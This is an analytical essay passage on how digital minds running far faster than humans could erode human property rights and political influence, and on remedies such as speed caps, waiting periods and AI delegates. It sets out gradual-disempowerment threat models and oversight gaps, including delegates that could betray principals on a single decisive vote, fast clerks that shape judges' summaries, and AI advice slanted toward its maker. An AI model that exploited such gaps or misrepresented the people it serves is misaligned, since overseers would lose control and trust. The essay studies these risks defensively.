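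Frightened governments can be much quicker. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended thirteen days later. On the first day most of his advisers favoured an air strike. He settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument.

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes the remark alongside its version of the crisis sped up tenfold. Deciding in one day instead of thirteen is only a 13-fold speed-up. At a 1,000-fold speed-up (k = 1,000), the crisis would fit into 19 minutes. If humans still took thirteen days, their digital opponents would have 36 subjective years to prepare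 for the response.

### How long does erosion take?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the point of no return as permanent disempowerment, when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of ever getting it back.

Hungary moved a long way toward that point without reaching it. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in May 2010 and used a two-thirds majority in parliament to replace the constitution in 2011. By the end of that year, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele and others were warning that he was dismantling democracy. Institutions took much longer to agree. The European Parliament asked for a sanctions procedure in September 2018, and Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, stopped classing Hungary as fully free in 2019. The European Union froze large sums of funding for Hungary in December 2022, and voters removed Orbán in the spring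 of 2026.

Experts noticed the erosion within two years, official bodies took more than eight years to agree about it, and removing the government took sixteen. At k = 1,000, those periods would be about 18 hours, three days and six days.

A human response lasting 3 years 9 months fits comfortably into sixteen years. It would still fit at k = 4, but at k = 10 a similar erosion would take only 19 months. Under the bottleneck formula, if a little under a quarter of the erosion ran on calendar time, humans could respond before it finished at any value of k. Sixteen years is a minimum for the erosion in Hungary, since Hungarians could still vote their government out.

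Some erosion is faster. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that its measure of legislative constraints on the American president fell by a third in 2025 alone, and calls the speed of the country's democratic decline "unprecedented in modern history". At k = 1,000, digital minds would live through a year in less than nine hours. The institute reports annually, so a change in January 2025 appeared in its assessment a year or more later.

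Recovery can also fail. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, cites a study of 102 attempts to turn back from autocratic rule between 1900 and 2023, nearly 70% of which led to democracy. But in the past thirty years, 90% of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture began sliding toward autocracy again within five years. Humans might therefore have to notice erosion and respond in time repeatedly.

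### Ten reasonable steps

Suppose a digital society's founding law says that nobody may take a human's property without consent or full payment. Its courts then make the following decisions, one every four subjective years:

1. A bank may freeze an account for a few minutes to check for fraud.
2. The freeze may continue until the owner confirms her identity.
3. An owner who hasn't answered after one subjective year counts as absent.
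4. A trustee may manage an absent owner's property so that it doesn't lose value.
5. The trustee may charge for this work.
6. The trustee may sell property that is standing idle, if the owner gets a fair price.
7. The buyer may pay in bonds instead of cash.
8. A fair price is one based on what the property earns in its present use.
9. The government may postpone payments on bonds in an emergency.
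10. A lasting shortage of electricity counts as an emergency.

A sensible judge could defend any of these, and human law already has rules for abandoned property and compulsory purchase. Together, these let a company buy a farm while its owner is asleep, because a subjective year at k = 1,000 lasts less than nine hours. The company can pay with bonds that nobody has to honour, and the wording of the founding law stays the same.

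The table shows what different reviews would find. It assumes that the four subjective years before the first decision begin on the day of a review.

| Review | Steps taken when first noticed, k = 10 | Time left before step 10, k = 10 | Steps taken when first noticed, k = 1,000 | Time left before step 10, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 2 | 3 years | 10 | None; step 10 came 50 weeks earlier |
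| Monthly | 1 | 3 years 7 months | 10 | None; step 10 came 16 days earlier |
| Continuous | 1 | 3 years 7 months | 1 | 13 days |

In the earlier examples, humans take about 2 years 9 months to interpret the evidence, agree on a response and act. At k = 10, even an annual review would leave just enough time if humans saw the danger in two decisions about fraud checks. They would more plausibly become alarmed at step 6, the first to allow a sale without the owner's agreement. An annual review would then leave one year and a continuous review 19 months, both too short.

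At k = 1,000, only continuous review is useful. It leaves humans thirteen days to respond, as long as the Cuban missile crisis lasted, or six days if nobody worries until step 6.

Humans could read every ruling. If the courts issued 1,000 rulings on human property per subjective year, about 2,700 would appear each day, and 140 lawyers who each read 20 a day could keep up. It would be much harder to notice that ten rulings out of 40,000 formed a pattern. Reviewers could make this easier by asking the courts the same questions every day, such as whether anyone may sell a farm while its owner is asleep, and comparing each answer with the founders' answer instead of the previous day's.

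### Why erosion is hard to see

Hungary's government also took steps that each looked ordinary. In 2013 Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate", made of rules that worked reasonably well in one democracy or another. Most of these rules would have passed a checklist that examined each one separately.

People also judge change against what they grew up with. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they underestimated the long decline. Scheppele similarly points out that the longer an autocracy lasts, the more people have known nothing else. An eighteen-year-old Hungarian who voted in 2026 was about two when Orbán took office.

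At k = 1,000 a thirty-year generation passes in eleven days, so many of the judges at step 10 might never have known the law as it stood before step 1. Humans have an advantage here, because an owner who read the guarantee two weeks ago still remembers what everyone took it to mean.

Official texts and ceremonies can hide a change in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical state where elections continue and politicians formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. An observer who checked only for a parliament and regular elections would find nothing wrong.

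Humans would probably also need fast minds to explain what fast minds had done. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets an answer that favours the company. The advice might be correct, but the person would have no easy way to tell. Delegates, fast AIs that watch on a human's behalf, would raise the same problem.

Relying on a machine also makes people worse at supervising it. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had left a task to an automated system had more trouble taking over when it failed than people who had been doing the task by hand.

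### What leverage would remain?

Noticing erosion helps little if people can't act on it. Hungarians could still vote their government out, and the EU could withhold money that the government wanted. Péter Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on a turnout of 79%, and the new government began working to recover €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such leverage depends on institutions needing people. Companies need humans as workers and customers: pay for work equals about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Even dictators depend on human police. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

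If AI does the work, generates most of the tax revenue and staffs the police, these pressures disappear. People without jobs can't exert pressure by striking. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores the result has less to fear. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, each company and ministry replaces people because its competitors are doing so, and those that refuse fall behind. The scenario doesn't assume that any AI plots against humans.

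Remedies can also move the weakness elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, humans can still buy things, but this leaves them dependent on a state that can function without them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that all humans would lose power. He argues that humans would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, so the income from AI's work would go to them. They could also tax anything that AIs earned. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. Davidson thinks a small group of humans is much more likely to end up with extreme power. He guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused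 by AI systems that didn't do what people intended, is in each case ten times more likely than all humans losing power while AI systems reliably did what people intended.

He also argues that people can understand a gradual danger better as it unfolds, and respond better than they could now. Speed threatens this part of his reply most. The forty subjective years of property rulings are gradual for the judges, but at k = 1,000 they take about two weeks for humans. However, Davidson also expects millions of AIs thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans to work on the problem. If those AIs are trustworthy, speed helps the defenders too.

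A more basic weakness in his argument about capital is that owners keep their shares only while courts uphold their title to them, and that is the protection under threat. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains more generally that many proposed solutions shift the hard part of keeping human influence to some other system, which then goes unexamined.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of England's aristocrats. They owned the land, had political connections and could see industry growing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He adds that kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. The kings are a weaker parallel for quiet erosion, because Parliament had to fight a civil war and execute Charles I along the way.

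Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, because these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects conflict to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will react to the prospect of them.

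The textile workers' revolt lasted about a year, which would give digital minds a thousand subjective years to respond at k = 1,000. Jedlička also admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Resistance has its best chance while digital minds still need humans to run power stations and build chips, because humans could credibly threaten to stop.

### Which signals could give warning?

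Hungary's case suggests that reaching agreement is the slowest step, so humans would gain most by deciding in advance what to measure and which results should trigger a response. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of laws. The table adapts this approach to human-protective norms.

| Signal | Warning sign | What could hide it |
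|---|---|---|
| Humans' share of property | It falls faster than growth elsewhere can explain | Humans are still getting richer |
| Court outcomes | Humans win fewer disputes with digital parties | Humans stop bringing cases they expect to lose |
| Decisions that humans can veto | The share falls, or officials override vetoes | Humans approve everything |
| Public revenue | Less of it comes from humans | Payments to humans continue |
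| Complexity of laws | Humans can't follow them without AI | The AI summaries are easy to read |

A fall in the human share of property is a better sign that humans are losing influence than that anyone has stolen from them or broken a promise. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, humans would be ten times as rich but would have much less influence over what the economy produced.

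The share of decisions that humans can veto is informative only if they would use the veto. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. It also warns that heavy use of AI doesn't show that people have lost control, since an AI that writes all of someone's code may give that person more power. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly hold in *Who's in Charge?* that deferring to an AI isn't a problem in itself.

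V-Dem's watchlist is a possible model for an early warning. Democracy Without Borders reports that the list names countries that seem close to a new decline, including Portugal and Cyprus. It also reports that V-Dem is less certain how to classify countries near the boundary between two types of regime. An alarm with a single threshold would have the same difficulty near its threshold, so the direction of change matters as well as the level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that tracking measures over time might reveal a loss of human control before its worst effects occur.

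Speed can make erosion easier to measure because court outcomes accumulate faster. Suppose humans normally win half of their disputes with digital parties. A statistical test on 250 cases would detect a fall to 40% about four times out of five, with a 1% false alarm rate. If the courts decided 1,000 such cases per subjective year, they would decide 250 in a little over two hours at k = 1,000. Someone other than the courts would have to count the outcomes and track how many claims humans abandoned.

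Even this test would give a false alarm about every nine days. If each alarm halted changes to human property law for one calendar day while people investigated, the digital society would wait nearly three subjective years each time, usually because of a false alarm. Its members would have good reason to want the alarm switched off.

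## Could speed limits and waiting periods protect slow humans?

If humans can't respond faster, they could try to slow digital politics down. A clock-speed cap would limit how fast a digital mind may run. A waiting period would let minds decide at any speed but delay when certain decisions take effect. A human-synchronized amendment rule would require a human vote before a protection could change, or a human election between the proposal and the final decision.

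| Design | What it slows | Who must enforce it | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-speed cap | All thinking by the capped minds | Inspectors with access to the hardware | Hidden hardware, or more copies at the legal speed |
| Waiting period | The effect of a decision | Courts and registries that refuse to act early | Emergency exceptions, or a new name for the same decision |
| Human-synchronized amendment | Changes to the legal text | Whoever certifies the vote and keeps the official text | Reinterpretation, neglect, or a new constitution |

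Only the cap slows persuasion, drift and ageing. Under the other two designs, digital minds at k = 1,000 could still argue for a thousand subjective years before each yearly vote. But the cap wouldn't stop an owner from replacing its digital minds with newer versions every month. It would also be hard to apply to AIs that aren't copies of human brains, because k has no exact meaning for them.

### Delays in financial markets

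Exchanges have long slowed machines down with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price move. American share markets stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without the pauses.

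China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. Traders who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell at once, which pushed prices closer to the closure threshold. Regulators suspended the system that evening. A digital faction that expected a speed cap in a month would have a similar reason to hurry, and at k = 1,000 it would have 83 subjective years to act.

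The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, mostly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Its own computers receive prices from other exchanges without that delay, so they can update some customers' orders before a fast trader can take advantage of an old price. Edwin Hu, an economist who studied IEX for the US market regulator, found that the quality of the wider market improved, if anything, after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

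IEX's delay is hundreds of times shorter than a blink. It protects slow investors only because a computer acts for them during the delay, so a delay meant to protect unaided humans would have to last as long as they take to respond. Traders who dislike the delay can also trade elsewhere, and most do. The exchange NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

A delay can hurt the people it is supposed to help if it has exemptions. In 2015 Canada's Alpha exchange began holding most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted some that fast traders used. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) found that this raised trading costs in the rest of the market.

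Batch auctions remove the reward for being slightly faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price gaps between share futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7 as competition forced traders to be faster, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

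Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at a single price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than others benefits only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, or about one time in 1,000. The case for this design is still mostly theoretical, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched in 2020 from batches every few seconds to continuous trading.

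A legislature could batch its decisions too. Suppose it voted on human protections only once per calendar year, and each vote carried the 0.5% risk that Caplan assumed for each generation. The protections would have a 78% chance of lasting fifty years, whatever the value of k. If it instead voted once per subjective year at k = 1,000, it would hold 50,000 votes in that time, and the protections would have practically no chance of lasting. However, the risk per vote might well be higher than 0.5% if legislators had spent a thousand subjective years between annual votes building up reasons for change.

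### Two papers a month

Scientific publishing has also begun to limit work that AI has sped up. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so the site's volunteer moderators needed to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support requests.

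Since 1 October 2026, the preprint server has limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence of the limit's effect, and the total might have been higher without it.

A limit on each person's submissions doesn't limit the total. If everyone obeyed the rule, October's papers came from at least 21,076 submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. Digital minds could get around a per-mind limit even more easily by making another copy.

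Digital minds couldn't get around a rule that required human time by making more copies of themselves. For example, if a human had to explain every proposed change to human property law in public, the available human time would limit the number of changes, however fast digital minds could write them. However, the human might only be reading out an AI's script.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the arXiv limit ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have rather than how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and she considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. Digital minds could make the same complaint about any rule that holds them to a human timetable.

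arXiv can at least enforce its limit, because it controls the site and can turn a paper away. For a waiting period to work as reliably, humans or someone they trusted would need similar control over the register of laws or property.

### Norway's election in between

Since 1814, Norway has required an election between proposing a constitutional amendment and adopting it. The Storting, Norway's parliament, describes the current rules in *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026). Members must propose an amendment in the first three years of a four-year term, and the next parliament votes on it in its own first three years. At least two-thirds of the 169 members must be present, and two-thirds of those voting must approve.

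The wait can therefore last from a little over one year to nearly seven. Tone Wilhelmsen Trøen, then president of the Storting, said in 2020 that the wait is meant to let voters affect the outcome. The constitution also requires parliament to publish each proposal beforehand, so voters know what the next parliament may decide.

Norway's procedure hasn't prevented change. Ginsburg and Melton count amendments in 67 different years, including at least three years in every decade since 1850 except the 1940s. They class it as fairly flexible because only two successive parliaments have to agree. Denmark's procedure is stricter. A proposal has to pass in parliament, pass again unchanged after an election, and then win a referendum with the support of at least 40% of the whole electorate. Langford and Berge (2019) suggest in *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective* that this may be why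 Denmark hasn't amended its constitution since 1953.

An election during the waiting period would give humans time, but it would give them a veto only if their votes could decide the result. If digital voters outnumbered humans a thousand to one, humans would need a separate vote to have a veto.

The amendment rule would also need protection. Three of the four constitutional proposals that Norway's Storting rejected on 3 February 2026 concerned the amendment procedure. If a digital legislature could abolish its waiting period by an ordinary vote, it could repeal human property rights the same day. If it had to observe the waiting period before abolishing it, humans would still get only one such wait. Requiring a human vote on any change to the rule would block both routes, at least on paper.

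### Would a digital government wait 2,000 years?

With a two-year waiting period, a legislator running at k = 1,000 who proposed to end a human protection would know that the vote was 2,000 subjective years away. That is 500 four-year terms of office, or about 67 thirty-year generations.

Human governments have kept to long timetables, but not ones as long as that. One grim precedent is the US constitution's protection of slave traders. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and also barred any earlier amendment of that clause. Congress obeyed for about twenty years and then banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

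The table converts the waits that these governments accepted into digital time.

| Wait | At human speed | Same subjective time at k = 10 | Same subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's shortest | 1 year | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| Norway's longest | 7 years | 8 months | 2.6 days |
| The US slave-trade clause | 20 years | 2 years | 7 days |

Humans took thirteen days to settle the Cuban missile crisis and, in the slower examples, about two years and nine months to interpret the evidence, agree and act. At k = 10, one of the waits that human governments have tolerated would be long enough for a crisis and nearly long enough for an ordinary response. At k = 1,000, none of them would be long enough even for a crisis.

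A digital government could get around the waiting rule without openly breaking it, because constitutional practice can change while the text stays the same. In 1884 Norway's parliament impeached the king's cabinet in a dispute over whether he could veto constitutional amendments, and the opposition leader formed a government with majority support in parliament. Langford and Berge describe how governments gradually came to accept that they had to resign after losing a vote of no confidence, a duty that parliament added to the constitution only in 2007. The text still lets the king choose his cabinet, but in practice the prime minister does.

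The change in Norway made government more democratic, but practice can also depart from a text in ways that make government less democratic. The 123 years from 1884 to 2007 would take 45 days at k = 1,000, so sixteen such changes could happen one after another during a two-year wait.

Ekeli argues in *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?* that very burdensome amendment procedures lead courts and politicians to change constitutions informally. In the United States, for example, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have let it regulate child labour, but too few states ratified it. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law restricting child labour anyway, by reading Congress's existing powers more broadly.

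A law could limit reinterpretation by attaching the wait to an action instead of a text. For example, a land registry could refuse to transfer a human's house until ninety calendar days after notifying the owner. A judge who found a new reading of "property" would still have to wait for the registry. But ninety days is 246 subjective years at k = 1,000. A digital buyer who valued a purchase 1% less for each subjective year of waiting would pay only about 8% of the normal price. Letting owners waive the wait would avoid this discount, but fast and persuasive buyers would press them to waive it.

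### When a delay hastens a break

A waiting period that nobody can shorten may lead a government to discard the whole constitution. Elkins and colleagues expected rigid constitutions to do well enough where technology and society change slowly, but to "die young" where change is rapid and neither amendment nor reinterpretation can keep up. A society running at k = 1,000 is an extreme case of rapid change.

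Their survival figures give a rough idea of how much rigidity might shorten a constitution's life. If the yearly risk stays constant, a flexible constitution's 70% chance of reaching age 50 implies a half-life of 97 years, and a rigid one's 13% chance implies 17 years. At k = 1,000, the 97 years become five weeks and the 17 years become six days. The comparison comes from human states whose amendment rules differed in many ways besides delay, so it can't show how much a waiting period alone would matter.

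Bolivia's 1828 constitution, which Elkins and colleagues mention, imposed an extreme waiting period by forbidding any amendment before 1838. But Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831.

Norway's success doesn't refute this worry, because its wait is short compared with the time Norwegian society takes to change. For minds at k = 1,000, the same calendar wait would last at least a thousand subjective years. A digital constitution with the usual half-life of 19 subjective years would have a 90% chance of outlasting the wait only if the wait were no longer than about one calendar day.

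A narrower rule, with a waiting period only for changes to a short list of human protections, should create less pressure, because digital minds could amend the rest of their constitution as quickly as they liked. Human constitutions already set different rules for different clauses. Ginsburg and Melton note that Myanmar's requires a referendum for some amendments but not others, and that Norway's forbids any amendment that contradicts its principles or spirit. Such protection isn't always benign, since Fiji's 2013 constitution used it for clauses that grant immunity from prosecution.

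Ekeli's design makes long waits rarer. Legislators or citizens could propose an amendment, which would need a simple majority in two successive parliaments, with at least a year between the votes, and a majority in a referendum. One-third of legislators could demand a second referendum two years later. In a mixed society, human representatives could hold a similar power, so that only the few changes that alarmed them would face a long wait and the rest would go through quickly.

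The remaining pressure to break the rule depends on how much digital minds give up to protect humans. They might tolerate a 2,000-year wait if it protected a few farms and pensions that used a ten-thousandth of their resources. They would have far more reason to break the rule early on, when humans might still own most of the economy.

### Could everyone agree to run slowly?

A speed cap would keep a wait of two calendar years from lasting 2,000 subjective years for digital minds. If everyone ran at k = 10 instead of k = 1,000, the half-life of a constitution would rise from a week to nearly two years. But the cap would have to apply almost everywhere, because one fast society could overtake all the slow ones.

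Competitors might welcome a speed cap they could trust. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a $100 contract, each makes $40 on average at the starting speed and $10 after two costly rounds of speeding up. A cap would let both keep the $40, but a firm that secretly broke it could make $80. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed $400 per contract to outweigh the extra $40. No authority today could reliably impose such a penalty on a powerful state, which might also gain far more than money by cheating.

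Detection would have to be fast as well. If everyone else ran at human speed, a cheat running at k = 1,000 would gain 83 subjective years between monthly inspections. To keep its lead below one subjective year, inspectors would have to catch it within about nine hours.

Inspectors couldn't detect speed limit violations from electricity use alone. If the computing a mind needs is proportional to its speed, one mind at k = 1,000 needs about as much as a thousand minds at human speed, so a legal data centre and an illegal one could use the same number of chips and the same power. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to what the chips were doing. A register of advanced chips would show them where to look, and it would be easier to start while only a few companies can make such chips.

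Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will have to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers, though they don't propose a speed cap. They suggest protecting privacy with a digital inspector that would have full access, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They also warn that cryptography might make some activities easier to hide.

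An inspector at human speed would be at a severe disadvantage, because a suspect at k = 1,000 would have six subjective weeks to move or disguise evidence during a one-hour visit. Inspectors would probably have to be exempt from the cap, which would make them the fastest minds in the world and the ones humans would have to trust most.

How much a speed limit would reduce output depends on the kind of work. Jobs that divide easily would lose little, since many slow minds could share them, but sequential work would be slowed greatly. If each step depended on the last, medical reasoning that takes fifty years at human speed would take eighteen days at k = 1,000. A cap meant to protect humans could therefore lead to the deaths of people who needed the resulting treatment sooner.

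Speed limits could also deprive the slowed minds of experience. On Bostrom and Shulman's view that subjective time is proportional to speed, a mind held to k = 1 has a thousandth of the experience each calendar year that it would have at k = 1,000. If it can run for as long as it likes, the cap delays its life without shortening it. If its owner will delete it in a year, it loses 999 subjective years. Other minds could use the freed hardware to live those years, but that wouldn't make up for the deleted mind's loss.

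Bostrom and Shulman argue that AIs restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, especially if the compensation can come after the danger has passed. A government could save a copy of each slowed mind and promise it extra running time later. That promise would also have to last, which raises the separate question of whether it is fair to bind minds that never agreed to the cap.

### Slowing only the officials

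Capping only the speed of political offices would sacrifice much less economic output. The economy could run at k = 1,000 while the judges, legislators and registrars who controlled human protections ran at human speed. A few thousand officials would need little hardware, which could be kept in a few buildings that humans could visit. Scientists could keep working at full speed, and a company wouldn't gain a commercial advantage merely by leaving the system.

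Slow officials would frustrate the digital minds they governed. A two-week court hearing would last 38 subjective years for digital parties at k = 1,000, so they would soon set up private courts that could decide in an afternoon of their own time. If slow officials handled everything, power would probably shift to these private courts. A better system would leave disputes among digital minds to fast courts and reserve slow courts for cases in which a human could lose life, property or political standing.

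The division of cases between fast and slow courts would then be open to manipulation. A fast court could rule that a dispute over the electricity supply concerned only digital companies, even if the ruling cut off power to a human town. To prevent this, slow officials would need the final say on which cases were theirs, and the fast minds running the power station would have to obey them.

Slow officials would also depend heavily on fast staff. In the year between two court sittings, the society outside could produce a thousand years of new customs, inventions and legal arguments. A judge at human speed would have to rely on a summary from a fast clerk, who would have had centuries to choose the wording. If the speed limit applied only to the judge, much of the decision would be left to the clerk.

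## Could fast AI delegates keep slow humans represented?

Humans will need fast minds to follow what other fast minds are doing, so several writers propose giving humans AI delegates. A delegate runs as fast as the digital population and watches, argues, bargains or votes for a slower human, its principal. In the earlier example of the ten court rulings, a company could buy a farm while the farmer slept. A delegate could answer the company's notice, refuse the sale and appeal during that time.

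Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually be able to shape and inspect an AI's motives well enough to give people "highly aligned agents". They also suggest guardian AIs to stand between people and very persuasive AIs, and personal assistants to help people judge other AIs' arguments. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes advisers so reliably honest that politicians of every party could use them.

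The idea of letting such an AI vote comes from work on augmented democracy, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces to a 2018 proposal by César Hidalgo. A voter today must choose a party's whole bundle of policies. With a software agent acting on her views, she could take a separate position on each policy. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI that votes on all legislation, while the citizen decides how much freedom it has and when to step in. Both proposals are for human societies, where people already lack the time to follow every bill.

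Delegates would help humans use their power in time, but wouldn't give them more of it. A digital majority would outvote even perfect delegates. Delegates would be most useful where humans have a veto, own property or can go to court.

### What a delegate would do

A delegate first has to learn what its principal wants. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI interviews each user, keeps notes on the answers and uses them to write opinions in online debates while the user is away. People may not be candid with such an AI, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how they might strategically choose what to reveal. For example, someone who wants a 10% tax and expects the group to settle on an average has a reason to tell her delegate 5%.

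The principal also has to decide what the delegate may do alone. The table shows one possible division for a weekly meeting and a delegate at k = 1,000.

| Decision | Who decides | Delay for the digital side |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a notice or appealing against a ruling | The delegate | None |
| Settling a small claim | The delegate, but the principal can cancel at the next meeting | Up to 19 subjective years until the settlement is final |
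| Selling a home or giving up a legal protection | The principal, in advance | Up to 19 subjective years until anything happens |

The middle row is a veto window, which *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) recommends for AI bargaining. But few digital companies would want a settlement that a human could cancel 19 years later, so they would press to move decisions into the top row.

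Principals could shorten the delays by being on call. A principal who answered her phone within ten minutes would keep the other side waiting for up to one subjective week. For questions that concern all humans, a panel on duty around the clock could spend an hour, or six subjective weeks, on each.

Auditors could test a delegate on questions that its principal had answered privately and check a sample of its votes. Most people can't inspect a neural network themselves, so Shulman suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that each political faction could have experts it trusts build or audit its own AI. If AIs from rival factions gave the same answer to a factual question, people would have good reason to believe it.

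### One hour a week

A person who spends one hour a week on politics would supervise a delegate that had lived about 19 subjective years since their last meeting. At 250 words a minute, she could read 15,000 words in that hour, or about two words for each subjective day the delegate had lived since they last met.

Suppose the delegate casts 100 votes per subjective year and she needs two minutes to review each one.

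| Speed of the delegate | Its time between meetings | Votes since the last meeting | Share she can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 10 weeks | 19 | All |
| k = 100 | 1.9 years | 190 | 16% |
| k = 1,000 | 19 years | 1,920 | 1.6% |

Above about k = 16, she can no longer review everything. A random sample of 30 votes would probably still expose a careless delegate. If a tenth of its votes were wrong, she would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong vote. But if it betrayed her on a single decisive vote, she would have a 98% chance of missing it. She could ask the delegate to show her the most important votes, but then the AI she was checking would choose the evidence.

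The limit is much looser for people who work together. If their delegates all voted the same way on the same bills, 64 people giving an hour each could review all 1,920 votes at two minutes per vote. But they would do so after the votes were cast, and two minutes is very little time to understand a bill from a society with centuries of unfamiliar law.

People may not use the hour anyway. Habermolt emails its users each week about one of their agent's recent actions, chosen for its risk of misrepresenting them. The site had hosted 140 debates by May 2026, and Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose opinions came from the site's own agents had ever revised an opinion. Some of the rest were probably satisfied, and people would presumably take more care if their homes were at stake. A correction also changed only the agent's future actions. Its earlier opinions on similar questions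 stayed up unless the user found and corrected each one, which would be hopeless with 19 years of votes.

### How well can AI predict a person's views?

The best evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), which they have since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey without seeing those answers. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again.

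| Prediction method | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, race and party were barely more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview helped much more, and removing a random 80% of the transcript only lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. With both sources, the model matched a person's original answers about 92% as well as the person's own later answers did. People often misread relative scores like this as the share of answers the model got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% often quoted from an earlier version of the study is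 also relative to people's own consistency.

The results are worse for bargaining. Park and colleagues also had participants play games in which they could share real money or trust a partner with it. Interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions, which were no better than assuming everyone made the average choice. The simulated people also chose more like profit-maximizers than the real ones, and their opinions followed their ideology more closely. A delegate built this way might be greedier and more partisan than its principal.

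Predictions of policy choices look similar. Gudiño-Rosero used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. After training on half of the participants, the best model correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models he tested were more accurate for liberals and for university graduates. The models were small and are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better.

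The direction of delegates' errors can matter more than their number. Suppose 60% of people support a measure and each delegate has a 77% chance of voting as its principal would, whichever side the principal is on. About 55% of the delegates would vote for the measure, and in a large population it would still pass. Now suppose every opponent's delegate votes correctly, but slightly more than one in six of the supporters' delegates vote against the measure. It fails, although almost 90% of all delegates voted correctly.

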